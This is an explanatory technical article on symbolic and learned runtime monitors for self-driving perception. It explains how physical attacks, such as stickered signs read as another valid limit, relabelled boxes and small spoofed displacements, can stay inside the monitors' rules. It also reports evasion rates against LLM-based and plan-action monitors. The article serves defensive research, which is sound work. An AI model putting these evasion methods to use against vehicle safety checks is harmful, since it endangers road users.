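# Symbolic monitors and adversarial perceptions that remain physically plausible

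## What a symbolic monitor checks

A self-driving car or drone acts on a description of its surroundings that software derives from sensor data. The description might include a pedestrian twelve metres ahead, a truck in the next lane and a speed limit of 35. Neural networks produce most of it, and their mistakes are hard to predict. A symbolic monitor is a separate component that checks the description against explicit rules about objects, motion and context. For example, pedestrians do not move at motorway speed, and a parked car does not jump a lane between two camera frames. If the description breaks a rule, the monitor raises an alarm, and the vehicle can slow down, stop or hand control to a person.

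Much of the work on symbolic monitors concerns accidental faults, but an attacker can choose the error. Printed patterns, projected light and false signals can make a perception system report something untrue, and some of these false reports break no rule. In those cases, how much a monitor helps depends on what it compares the report with.

### From sensor to planner

Perception begins with raw sensor data. Cameras produce images, and LiDAR measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. A detector, usually a neural network, finds the objects in each frame and gives each one a class, a confidence score and a bounding box, which is a rectangle or 3D box around the object. A tracker then links each object's boxes across frames into a track, which is used to calculate the object's speed and heading. Where several sensors cover the same scene, sensor fusion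 combines their data into one estimate. The resulting perception report gives the class, position, size and motion of each object, and the vehicle's own position. The planner uses this report to decide how to steer and brake.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, model a perception pipeline as a graph of modules and the outputs that pass between them. They separate modules from outputs because engineers can rarely measure whether a module is failing, but can check whether its output is plausible and agrees with other outputs. A monitor built this way needs no access to the inside of the neural network.

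The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) sorts monitors by whether they examine the perception system's input, its inner activations or its output. Symbolic monitors mostly examine the output, because a rule about pedestrians can only be applied once pedestrians have been identified. But *TRIM* (2026), a learned monitor that reads activations inside a LiDAR detector, starts from the observation that a missed object may leave no candidate detection. In that case, a rule applied to the output has nothing to test.

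One remedy is to give the monitor direct access to some sensor data. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) place a small monitor beside the main pipeline and give it both the perception report and the raw LiDAR points. They concede that a monitor simpler than the system it checks can detect only some of that system's errors, but it needs little enough computation to run on safety-certified hardware.

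### Reasonableness monitors

Leilani Gilpin developed an early and very general version of the idea at MIT. *Reasonableness Monitors* (Gilpin, 2018) sets the goal of building a machine whose parts can each explain what their neighbours are doing. If no explanation is possible, that is evidence that a part has failed or been subverted, or that communication has broken down. *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems* (Gilpin, 2019) defines reasonableness more narrowly, as compliance with a set of commonsense rules.

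*Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) gives the fullest account. The monitor receives a sentence such as "a mailbox crosses the street", and a parser identifies the actor, verb and object. The program then looks the words up in ConceptNet, a public network of everyday concepts and the relations between them, and assigns the verb to one of a few primitive physical acts, such as moving, grasping or propelling. Each act limits what can perform it. Crossing is a kind of moving, which requires an animate actor (vehicles count as animate). A mailbox is an object, so the monitor labels the sentence "unreasonable". If the sentence also says "in a hurricane", the monitor finds it reasonable, because the act becomes propelling and a storm can propel a mailbox.

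*A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines* (Gilpin and Kagal, 2019) reports 82% accuracy on 100 such descriptions, half of them reasonable. ConceptNet caused 14 of the 18 errors and the parser caused the other four. In one ConceptNet error, the monitor accepted a hamburger crossing the street because ConceptNet lists a hamburger as food and food as an animal. The monitor made no mistakes on 24 vehicle plans, which covered every combination of four traffic-light states, three motions and a pedestrian present or absent. Gilpin wrote both test sets, so the scores measure how well the rules match their author's judgment, not how well the monitor performs on the output of a real perception system.

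Gilpin notes a limitation that matters more for attacks. Image-captioning systems often produce captions that are reasonable but incorrect, describing a sensible scene other than the one in the image. Testing whether a caption fits its image is, in Gilpin's words, "much harder to enforce" than the commonsense rules.

### The kinds of rule

The simplest rules fix the properties of a class. A stop sign has eight sides, and a pedestrian's height lies within certain limits.

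Motion rules compare reports over time. The monitor of Buerkle and colleagues takes an object's speed and heading at two successive moments and computes the acceleration and turn rate that would connect them. It raises an alarm if either exceeds what is physically realistic. It also predicts the object's next position and compares the prediction with the next measurement. The difference is the residual, and the motion counts as implausible when

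distance between predicted and measured position > γ × (error margin of the prediction + error margin of the measurement)

where engineers set γ to make the check more or less sensitive.

Other rules relate objects to each other. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) includes a rule, written in the logic programming language Prolog, that the vehicles in a lane should be standing still when the light at their intersection is red. If they are moving, that is a reason to doubt a reported red light. Rules can also use context. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021), a design for driving by commonsense rules, gives the example of a 35 speed limit sign misread as 85, which is too high for a city. A map that stores the limit for each street would allow a stricter test.

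A monitor's rules can also require sensors to agree. Buerkle and colleagues divide the ground around the vehicle into cells and use the LiDAR points to estimate whether each cell is occupied. A reported object that covers no occupied cell is probably a ghost, and an occupied cell outside every reported object suggests that the system missed one. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, compare relations between objects. They build one graph from the camera image and another from the LiDAR data, with objects as nodes and relations such as "in front of" as links. They test each graph against commonsense constraints and look for links that differ between the two.

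Engineers who want to state such rules exactly can use a temporal logic, a formal language for claims about how things change over time. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a monitor for rules in Spatio-temporal Quality Logic, which can refer to individual objects, their classes and confidence scores, and the overlap of their boxes. They connected it to a driving simulator, an object detector and a tracker, and wrote two rules:

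- If the detector reports an object with confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, then the previous frame must contain the same object with confidence above 0.7.
- An object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%: area(box now ∩ box before) / area(box now) ≥ 0.3.

With ten objects in the scene, each rule took less than a millisecond per frame to check. The rules are stated precisely but can still be quite permissive. A box of constant size can shift sideways by up to 70% of its width between consecutive frames and still satisfy the overlap rule. For a car 1.8 m wide, viewed from behind at a constant distance, that is about 1.26 m.

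### The acceptance region

A monitor passes a report when every constraint holds. If the constraints are C1 to Cn, the reports that pass form the set

A = { r : C1(r) and C2(r) and … and Cn(r) }

This set is the monitor's acceptance region, A. A pass shows only that the report lies in A, so a false report in A also passes.

A hypothetical monitor has one rule for pedestrians, which requires a height between 0.5 and 2.1 m and a speed below 10 m/s. It receives three reports, each of a pedestrian.

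| Report | What is really there | Reported height | Reported speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | A person walking | 1.7 m | 1.4 m/s | Pass |
| Impossible | A car with the wrong label | 1.5 m | 22 m/s | Alarm |
| False but possible | An empty road | 1.7 m | 1.4 m/s | Pass |

No choice of limits can separate the true report from the false but possible one, because both give the monitor identical numbers. Tighter limits would exclude some false reports, but also children and runners. Even the limits in the example reject a crawling toddler or a champion sprinter. Those rejections add to the false alarm rate, the share of attack-free cases that raise an alarm.

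Adding rules can shrink the acceptance region A but never enlarge it. However, rules about what is possible in general cannot reduce A to only the true report, because the monitor has to accept every ordinary scene the vehicle may meet. For example, A must include both a report of an empty road and a report of a road with a pedestrian on it, even though at least one of them is false at any given moment.

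A monitor can reject a false but physically plausible report if it has independent evidence, meaning information about the same fact from a source the attacker does not control. For example, it can reject a reported pedestrian if the LiDAR grid has no occupied cell at that location, even though the same report could pass a minute later. If the attacker also controls the LiDAR, they can make its grid match the false report, and this check no longer excludes it.

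Symbolic monitors are especially likely to miss objects omitted from the perception report. A rule that begins "for every pedestrian in the report" holds automatically when the report contains no pedestrians. The first rule of Balakrishnan and colleagues takes each object in the current frame and checks for it in earlier frames, so an object that disappears permanently never violates the rule. The monitor raises an alarm only if the object reappears in the middle of the image.

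False reports about something that is present can stay inside the region in three ways. One is to substitute another valid value. The context rule tests only whether a value is sensible for the place, so it rejects the 85 sign in a city but accepts a 35 sign misread as 45, since many city streets have a limit of 45.

An attacker can also evade the monitor by changing correlated properties together. The monitor can normally detect a car mislabelled "pedestrian" by its wide box and high speed. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues point out that an attacker who anticipates this check must also turn the box from horizontal to vertical. This is harder than changing only the label, but the object then satisfies the rules on class and shape, even though both properties are wrong.

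Finally, a false report can stay within the allowance for noise. Every measurement is slightly off, so every usable rule has a margin. For the LiDAR grid, Buerkle and colleagues derive the smallest position error that the check is guaranteed to detect:

dx_min = √2 × (cell size + safety margin) + γ × (uncertainty of the object's border)

For example, with cells of 0.2 m and a margin of 0.1 m, the first term alone is 0.42 m. Their motion check also misses errors below a minimum size. If speed measurements have an error margin of 1 m/s, a false change in speed must exceed about 1.4 m/s before the acceleration limit can detect it, however short the interval. They consider position errors typically dangerous at about 1 m and speed errors at about 3 m/s, but an attacker can do damage with smaller ones. In a case study in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), successive false displacements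 of 0.31, 0.63 and 0.91 m made another vehicle appear to drift into the car's path, and the car braked hard.

### What the attacker knows and controls

A check designed for accidental errors can rest on assumptions that fail under attack. Buerkle and colleagues treat ghost objects as a matter of comfort, and errors that place an object too close as mostly harmless, because the vehicle only becomes more cautious. This is reasonable for random faults, but an attacker who wants a car to stop on a motorway would try to cause these errors.

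The relevant attacker works from outside and can alter surfaces, project light, send messages that the vehicle accepts, or spoof a sensor by feeding it a false signal that it registers as real. The attacker cannot reach the vehicle's internal network or the monitor's software. Man and colleagues set the same limit, reasoning that someone inside the network could take over the whole vehicle anyway.

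They assume the attacker knows the neural networks' parameters, and they distinguish attackers who ignore the defence from those who mount an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) assume only that the attacker knows the general architecture, though they also test adaptive attacks. The stronger assumption seems right for a symbolic monitor. Its rules come from traffic law, physics and human body sizes (Gilpin took the driving rules from the Massachusetts driver's handbook), so an attacker can guess most of them without stealing anything.

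An attacker's control over sensors matters more than the attacker's knowledge. Hallyburton and Pajic say that comparing sensors adds security if attackers cannot consistently compromise all of them at once. Consistency matters because two false signals that contradict each other are easier to catch than one.

A phantom that appears in only one frame breaks the rule that an object must have existed in the previous frame, so the attacker has to keep up the deception while the vehicle moves and the viewing angle changes. But an attacker with enough time can change a value slowly enough that no single step exceeds the noise allowance.

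### Handwritten rules and learned checks

Many consistency checks contain no handwritten rules. Man and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, PercepGuard, to predict an object's class from its track, and it raises an alarm when the prediction differs from the detector's label. They argue that experts cannot describe a vehicle's movement deterministically, the way they can fully specify a stop sign's shape. *AD²* (2026) likewise trains a model to learn what consistency looks like from overlapping camera views and successive moments. PhySense combines explicit rules for interactions between objects with learned models for appearance and behaviour.

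The line between symbolic and learned monitors is also blurred because a neural network usually supplies the values that symbolic rules test. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls the learned modules that turn sensor data into logical propositions "brittle" and instead proposes rules over distances between a network's internal representations. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) keeps the logical formulas, uses a network to estimate from images how far each condition is from being violated, and attaches statistical guarantees to the estimates. Such guarantees normally assume that the vehicle encounters the same kind of data as in calibration, and an attacker tries to break that assumption.

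Much of the experimental evidence concerns learned checks and applies only partly to symbolic monitors. Both kinds of check accept some set of reports, and a false report inside that set passes. However, detection rates, the share of attacks that raise an alarm, do not carry over from learned checks to symbolic ones. A network fitted to driving data may be stricter than any height-and-speed rule, because it learns how pedestrians usually move as well as how fast they can. It may also be erratic and accept a strange track that a plain limit on acceleration would reject. Determining what a handwritten rule would have done requires examining the reported values themselves.

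*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports a result that probably transfers to symbolic monitors. Its attack shifts an object's bounding boxes slightly without changing its class, and PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attack scenes. The correct label and small shifts are enough to explain that low figure, whatever the quirks of PercepGuard's network. A handwritten rule with a normal allowance for noise would have had just as little to flag.

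## An altered traffic sign that reads as another valid sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known attack on traffic sign recognition. The researchers computed a pattern of black and white stickers that made a neural network classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They shaped the pattern to resemble graffiti so that people who noticed it would not be suspicious.

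The network gave the wrong reading every time when the camera stood still, at 15 combinations of distance and angle. In video from a car approaching the sign at up to 20 mph, it gave the wrong reading in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A poster that covered the whole sign with a fainter pattern worked in every frame. The researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand, so the network did not have to find it. With looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the intended reading about 70% of the time.

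A monitor can catch this error with a simple rule that checks whether the sign has the right shape and color for its label. In the United States a stop sign is a red octagon and a speed limit sign is a white rectangle, so a red octagon labeled "speed limit 45" breaks the rule. But the classifier outputs only a label, so the monitor needs another component to measure the shape, and that component has to keep working when there are stickers on the sign.

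### Checking the label against the shape

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) built a system of this kind in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. A main network classifies the sign. Auxiliary detectors each check for a narrower property, such as an octagonal border, and if-then rules connect their outputs to the sign's class. An example of a permissive rule is "if the border is an octagon, this is a stop sign", and the converse, "if this is a stop sign, the border is an octagon", is a preventative rule.

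The rules are not absolute. Each one has a weight, as does the main network, and the system scores every possible answer:

score = bias + (main network's weight, if the answer agrees with it) + (weights of all the rules the answer satisfies)

The probability of an answer is proportional to e^score, and the system picks the most probable one.

For the stickered stop sign, the main network predicts that it is not a stop sign, but the detectors find an octagon. Labeling it a stop sign contradicts the main network but satisfies both rules. Rejecting that label agrees with the main network and satisfies the preventative rule, which applies only to stop signs, but breaks the permissive rule. If the biases are equal, the stop sign label therefore wins whenever the permissive rule has a larger weight than the main network. In the opposite attack, where a speed limit sign passes for a stop sign, the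 preventative rule plays the same role. The weights are learned in training, and a detector that stays accurate under attack gets a larger one.

Gürel and colleagues also worked out when the rules are certain to help. Suppose there are n rules of each kind. Each detector has a truth rate α, the chance that it is right in the cases its rule is meant to settle, and a false rate ε, the chance that it is wrong in the other cases. The full system beats the main network if

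γ > √( 4/(n + 1) × ln( 1/(1 − a) ) )

where a is the main network's accuracy over clean and attacked signs together. The quantity γ pools the quality of all the components:

γ = ( main network's accuracy − ½ + sum of α for one kind of rule − sum of ε for the other kind ) / (n + 1)

The inequality must hold separately for clean and attacked signs, and for whichever kind of rule gives the lower γ. In practice, this requires many detectors that are right much more often than wrong, even under attack. The proof also assumes that the components' errors are independent, given the true sign and whether an attack is present.

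This condition is hard to meet. In the sticker experiment, the main network classified every clean sign correctly and 5% of the attacked ones, so a is 0.525 if clean and attacked signs are equally common. The researchers used one rule of each kind per sign, which makes the right-hand side about 1.22. γ is always below 1, so the condition fails. Even with perfect detectors, the inequality would require five rules of each kind. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the system can still improve on the main network without meeting it. The evidence that it does so is experimental.

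The evidence that the system resists this attack is good. The researchers digitally added the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues to 40 images of stop signs. The main network alone recognised two of the 40, and the full system recognised 35, with no loss on clean signs. One reason for the gain is that before an auxiliary detector judges the border, a program deletes everything else in the picture, including anything stuck on the middle of the sign. Gains against noise spread over the whole image were smaller. Accuracy rose from 43% to 72% at a moderate noise level, and from 4% to 26% at the highest level.

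The attackers in these tests had full knowledge of only the main network. Some parts of the system do not allow the usual attack methods, so the researchers trained a single network to imitate the whole system and attacked that copy. An attacker who targeted the border detectors directly might do better, particularly as nearly all of them share the main network's architecture.

The theory gives a lower bound on average accuracy, so it also does not certify any individual sign. A certified defence proves that, for a given image, no change below a set size can alter the output. Gürel and colleagues observe that such proofs covered only very small changes to the pixels, which excludes most stickers. Extending a certificate to a system with rules would require a bound on how much an attacker can change the outputs of all the detectors at once.

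### A limit of 35 that reads as 45

The shape rule works on the stop sign because the attacker's chosen label belongs to a different kind of sign. It does nothing if the attacker changes one speed limit into another. Gürel and colleagues' experiment included German signs for limits of 20, 50 and 120, which all have the same border. Their border rules could distinguish a speed limit from a stop sign, but only a separate digit reader could distinguish the three limits.

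For an American 35 sign that the perception system reports as 45, the usual checks give these results:

| Check | What the monitor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | A white rectangle, as for every speed limit | Pass |
| Position and motion | A fixed object beside the road at normal height | Pass |
| Permitted value | 45 is a limit that real signs show | Pass |
| Context | Many city streets have a limit of 45 | Pass |
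| Agreement over time | 45 in every frame | Pass |
| Second reading of the digits | 35 or 45, depending on the reader and the attack | Uncertain |
| Map | A stored limit of 35, if the map is current | Alarm |

The first four checks pass because the sign's shape, position and context really are those of a speed limit sign, so the attacker does not need to forge them.

The attack may also be easier to carry out than the stop sign attack. When Eykholt and colleagues altered a right-turn warning sign, some of the failed attempts were classified as a different warning sign instead of the intended label. They suggest that small changes are enough to make a classifier confuse signs that already look alike, and two speed limit signs can differ by a single digit. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes alterations that were harder for people to notice because they were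 tailored to speed limit signs. These signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving.

### A second reading

Whether a second reader helps depends on how the attacker altered the sign. If a person would still read 35 and only the network reads 45, a different reader may get 35, and the conflict raises an alarm. But if the attacker repaints the digit or replaces the whole sign, every competent reader, human or machine, would get 45. The perception system would have read the sign correctly, and only evidence about the road itself could show that the limit is wrong.

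Even in the first case, the second reader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, but patterns that fool one network often fool others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, took three published methods for hiding stop signs, designed the patterns using one set of networks and tested them on six others. On average, each method still worked in 36% to 43% of frames. If altered digits carried over at a similar rate, a second network would expose the false reading in somewhat more than half of the frames. An attacker who knew about the second network could design the pattern to fool both.

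Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use five detectors instead of two. They record each one's confidence score for a stop sign and treat a wide spread in the scores as evidence that perception has become unreliable. The method needs no knowledge of the attack. However, fog, a low sun and obstructions also impair the detectors or make them disagree, so disagreement alone does not reveal an attack. All five detectors were also trained on the same images, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

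Attacks on a sign classifier may be easier to detect from the image alone than with the help of the classifier's internal features. *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows* (Gasimov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes a runtime monitor that learns from clean signs to estimate how probable an image is and raises an alarm when the probability is low. A version that examined only the pixels detected attacks well, but one that also examined the classifier's internal features did much worse. Gasimov's explanation is that a successful attack gives the classifier the same features it would have for a real sign of the target class. If so, an altered 35 sign would produce the features of a normal 45, and the evidence of tampering would be in the pixels.

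Gasimov tested only digital noise, which leaves fine-grained traces across the whole image. The thesis lists stickers and attackers who know about the monitor as open problems. A sticker leaves a different kind of trace, and a monitor strict enough to flag it might also flag ordinary graffiti, dirt and snow.

### What a map adds

A map of speed limits is the most direct check on a 45 reading, and the only check in the table that also works against a repainted sign, provided the attacker cannot change the map too. The next sign is weaker evidence, because limits often change from one sign to the next.

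Cars read signs partly because maps are incomplete. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the detailed maps stored in a vehicle may not update at once, and that signs can appear without notice near roadworks or on school buses. The vehicle's estimate of its position can also drift. Where a 35 mph service road runs beside a faster road, a small error would make the monitor look up the wrong limit.

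An outdated map causes false alarms and can also confirm a false reading. Suppose a road has a permanent limit of 45, and a temporary sign lowers it to 35 during roadworks because workers may be standing next to the traffic. The map still contains 45, so the monitor raises a false alarm when the sign is correctly read as 35. If someone alters the sign to read 45, the false reading matches the map and passes the check.

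For this reason, a monitor should not always trust the map over the sign when they conflict. One cautious policy is to obey the lower of the two limits until there is further evidence. If the map is current, the vehicle then keeps to 35 when a sign has been altered to read 45, and it still slows for a genuine roadworks sign. The policy does not help if the map also gives 45. An attacker could also slow traffic by making a sign read lower than it should, although a very low limit on a fast road would fail the context check.

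### Language models as monitors

Every check so far needs someone to write the rule or choose the comparison in advance. A language model could in principle detect that a scene makes no sense even when no one has written a specific rule for it. Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* with a system called Hudson. Hudson turns the perception reports from several successive frames into a written description and sends it to a language model such as GPT-4. The prompt tells the model to check for three kinds of inconsistency: objects that do not suit the location, movements that do not fit an object's speed, and labels or positions that change suddenly. The model then chooses a driving action, such as slowing down or changing lanes.

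In simulated driving, GPT-4 detected 83% of 3,300 attacks of various kinds. It detected every attack that changed a stop sign into a speed limit sign, and it chose a safe action each time. Without the instructions used in these tests, GPT-4 flagged no attacks as inconsistent and acted safely in under 15% of cases.

The perfect score on stop signs depends on the model receiving clean frames before the attack begins. In the example Song and colleagues describe, the perception system labels the sign a stop sign in the first three frames, and the car starts to slow down. From the fourth frame on, the system labels it a speed limit sign. GPT-4 concludes that a sign cannot change like that and that the first label was probably correct. The researchers assume that the attacker cannot interfere before the perception system has started, so the model always has some clean frames. Its success rate fell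 when they supplied fewer.

This assumption holds when an attacker projects light onto a sign as the car approaches, but stickers are already on the sign when it comes into view. If every reading is 45, the label never changes and there is no earlier value to trust.

DiLu, one of the older driving agents in the study, gives some idea of what happens then. It received only the current frame, accepted the false speed limit and chose to accelerate. DiLu also lacked Hudson's instructions, so the comparison with Hudson is imperfect. A context rule could have caught that false limit, which was 100 km/h on a city street, but a false limit of 45 would give even a well-instructed model nothing odd to notice in the description.

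An imperfect attack can still leave a clue. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues failed to produce the intended reading in about 15% of the frames from the moving car. Wang and colleagues tested a version of the same method that hides a stop sign, and it worked in almost every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m. A car approaching such a sign would get one reading from far away and another close up, and a monitor could treat the change as suspicious. It would have to allow for changes in the readings of unaltered signs too, since distant signs are small and blurred. A stronger attack, the full poster of Eykholt and colleagues, left no such clue because it produced the same wrong reading in every sampled frame.

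GPT-4 is slow and sometimes raises false alarms, whether or not there are clean frames. It took 11.8 seconds on average to reply. At 43 km/h, the speed in one of the study's examples, a car covers about 140 m in that time and would probably have passed the sign. GPT-4 also flagged 7 of 100 ordinary scenes as inconsistent, five of them because the road was empty.

GPT-4 also did not always choose the right action after noticing a problem. When the attack added a fake stop sign, GPT-4 flagged 90% of the cases but avoided an unnecessary stop in only 13%. In one reply it called the sign's sudden appearance unrealistic but still recommended stopping. Stopping is defensible for a single car, though it is what the attacker wanted.

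Newer systems build the reasoning into the driving or robot model, which writes a plan and then acts on it. A monitor can check whether the action matches the plan. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested such a check on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into actions. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the check detected every attack that swapped an object's name in the written plan, but only 7% of text changes designed to evade it. For attacks on the image, the detection rate was between 19% and 38%.

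The weak result for images makes sense because the model derives both the plan and the action from the same picture. If it reads the limit as 45, it plans to drive at 45 and then does so. The check finds no mismatch because it compares the model's plan only with the model's own action.

### Remembered signs in commercial cars

Most of these results come from research networks and often assume an attacker who knows the network in detail. Production cars are harder to study because manufacturers keep their designs secret. Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks could hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four recent car models sold by popular brands. They created the patterns using public networks, printed them, and drove past the signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park.

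Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in every attempt. The other two, which both hid the stop sign from the same car, succeeded in all three attempts. No attack hid a speed limit sign from any car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which reported tests on research networks. An attacker without inside knowledge therefore cannot assume that a published pattern will work on a given car. But a pattern that does work may work reliably, and the attacker can test it by renting a car of the same model.

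In the same tests, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, covered it, waited for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed the spot. An attack that plants a false sign therefore has to work only once on such a car, but an attack that hides a real sign has to work at every moment when the car could read and store it.

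Wang and colleagues turn this into a formula. Divide the approach into m intervals, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let f be the chance that the attack works in any one of them. Then

chance of hiding a sign = f^m

chance of planting a sign = 1 − (1 − f)^m

With five intervals and f = 0.5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and plants a false one 97% of the time.

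Changing 35 to 45 combines the two, since the attacker has to suppress the true value and plant a false one. Wang and colleagues did not test this on the cars, so their low success rate does not apply to it. The outcome depends on how a car handles two values for the same sign. The attacker has the 97% chance if a single reading of 45 is enough to set the limit, but only a 3% chance if a single reading of 35 restores the true value.

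The car's memory can also hide the remaining clue to a sticker attack, which is a reading that changes as the car gets closer. The three cars that could read speed limits displayed a new limit only after passing the sign. A monitor connected to that display would receive a steady 45, even if the car had read 35 in some frames. To detect the change, the monitor needs the reading from each frame before the car's memory replaces them with a single value.

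## False labels and boxes that fit an object's expected shape and motion

A traffic sign doesn't move, so a monitor can check little more than its shape, text and location. For cars and pedestrians, a monitor can also check whether their movement fits their label. If an attacker makes a self-driving car label the vehicle in front as a person, the self-driving car may brake hard on a motorway, but a monitor can normally detect the false label because the box is too wide and the speed too high for a person.

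Three defences built on this idea, PercepGuard, PhySense and VOGUES, had average detection rates above 95% in their developers' tests against attackers who ignored the defence. A different team later retested two of them and found much lower rates against an attack that kept the properties that the defences check consistent.

### Inferring a class from a track

PercepGuard, the learned check of Man and colleagues, uses only an object's boxes. Each box consists of four numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its height and its width. The check runs as a loop:

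1. The tracker supplies the object's box in the newest frame.
2. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of its earlier inputs forward, updates that summary with the new box.
3. A final layer turns the summary into a probability for each class, such as 78% car and 5% person.
4. After a minimum number of frames, the program compares the most probable class with the detector's label and raises an alarm if they differ.

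Five frames, or a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second, are enough for a decision. The network never receives the image, so the check works the same way whether the attacker uses a sticker, a screen or a projector.

Man and colleagues trained the network on dashcam videos from American roads. A car ahead tends to stay near the centre of the picture, while a pedestrian on the pavement drifts towards the edge as the camera gets closer. On ordinary videos the network's false alarm rate was 5%.

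The researchers then simulated patches that made a widely used detector label cars as people. PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of the false labels when the attacker ignored it. Adaptive attackers also tried to alter the boxes. Against them, the detection rate was 98.7% for the smallest patch, 90.3% for the middle size and 85.7% for the largest, which could cover the back of most cars in the videos.

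When one car follows another at a steady 30 mph, the car in front hardly moves in the picture, and neither does a pedestrian seen from a stationary car. These attackers exploited that similarity, so they only had to turn the car's box from horizontal to vertical and could leave its position alone. The false report would also satisfy handwritten rules that people are taller than they are wide and cross the picture slowly.

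### Adding the vehicle's own speed

The boxes leave out how fast the camera is moving. For a vehicle directly ahead,

object's speed over the ground = own speed + rate at which the gap grows

An object that keeps a constant distance from a car doing 30 mph is also doing 30 mph, which rules out a pedestrian. Man and colleagues added the car's own velocity and the object's relative velocity to the network's inputs and retrained it on data from a driving simulator. They then tested it against adaptive attackers who could alter different things:

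| Data | Speed included | What the attacker alters | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real videos | No | A large patch on the car | 85.7% |
| Real videos | No | Nearly everything in view except the sky | 42.4% |
| Simulator | Yes | A large patch on the car | 99.4% |
| Simulator | Yes | Nearly everything in view except the sky | 96.9% |
| Simulator | Yes | The patch and the LiDAR | 97.9% |
| Simulator | Yes | The patch and the car's speed sensor | 85.3% |
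| Simulator | Yes | The patch and both sensors | 72.7% |

The rise from 85.7% to 99.4% cannot be attributed to speed alone, because the data also changed. The simulator had three object classes and the real videos had five, and Man and colleagues report no simulator result against adaptive attackers when speed is left out. Still, there is a good physical reason to expect speed to help.

The speed sensor matters more than the LiDAR because a growing or shrinking box already shows whether the gap is closing. Tampering with the speed sensor is also hard because an attacker has to place a device within a few centimetres of it, so it provides independent evidence against someone who controls only a screen on another vehicle. If the attacker falsifies all three sources, detection drops below the rate without any speed data. Man and colleagues attribute this to the larger network, which gives an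 attacker more inputs to manipulate.

### Two misses at walking pace

For road tests, the researchers mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a car with a dashcam. In other runs, they used a small projector on the following car's dashboard. They drove in a campus parking garage and, at night, on a campus street. Some attacks showed ordinary pictures of people or stop signs, and others showed computed patterns. When PercepGuard included speed in its checks, it detected 43 of 45 attacks.

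Both misses were pictures of people on the screen while the two vehicles were moving at 2 mph. People walk at that speed, so the label, track and speed were consistent with one another. A stricter speed limit would not help, because it would also reject real pedestrians. An unnecessary stop at 2 mph does little harm, and Man and colleagues expect a human driver to have time to step in.

None of the adaptive patterns evaded PercepGuard on the road. That result is weaker than it looks because the screen could reproduce only the smallest simulated patch, and PercepGuard had detected 98.7% of attacks with that patch even without using speed. The physical set-up also made the false boxes jump about, so they moved less like a walking person. The researchers estimated that matching the largest patch would take a 120-inch outdoor display costing about $40,000.

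### Size, texture, behaviour and interactions

A person-shaped box at walking pace may still surround something the size of a truck. PhySense, the system of Yu and colleagues, first estimates a 3D box for each object from the camera image and then collects four kinds of evidence about its class:

- **Size.** It compares the object's dimensions with those of each class in large driving datasets.
- **Texture.** It samples eight small regions of the surface and estimates which class they resemble, since vehicles are mostly metal and pedestrians mostly cloth.
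- **Behaviour.** A network assigns the movement to a category, such as a vehicle turning left.
- **Interactions.** Handwritten rules identify relations between nearby objects. A car with the wrong label still affects the traffic, for example because the driver behind it matches its speed.

The behaviour step combines a learned model with symbolic rules. The network gives each behaviour i a probability pᵢ. Rules then set cᵢ to 1 if the measured motion satisfies every constraint on that behaviour, and to 0 otherwise. The corrected probability is

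pᵢ × cᵢ / (sum of p × c over all behaviours)

Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "turning left", 0.3 to "stationary" and 0.2 to "going straight", but the object is moving at 10 m/s. The rules remove "stationary", and the other two probabilities rise to 0.71 and 0.29.

PhySense then treats the scene as a graph, with objects as nodes and interactions as links. It scores each possible set of labels:

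score = sum over objects (size and texture evidence + weighted behaviour evidence) + sum over interacting pairs (weight for that pair of labels)

PhySense selects the set of labels with the highest score. This approach resembles the weighted rules that Gürel and colleagues used for signs, extended to objects that move and affect each other. If an object's selected label differs from the detector's, PhySense raises an alarm and offers its own label as a correction.

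Yu and colleagues summarise their detection and correction rates as over 99%, though their detailed figures for three datasets range from 99.7% to 100% for detection and from 98.2% to 99.99% for correction. The false alarm rate was about 5% on two datasets and zero on the third. Many of the errors were confusions between cars and trucks, which rarely matter to a planner. All four kinds of evidence contributed. Removing size reduced the share of correct labels from 98.3% to 70.2%, and removing any one of the other three reduced it to between 83% and 89%.

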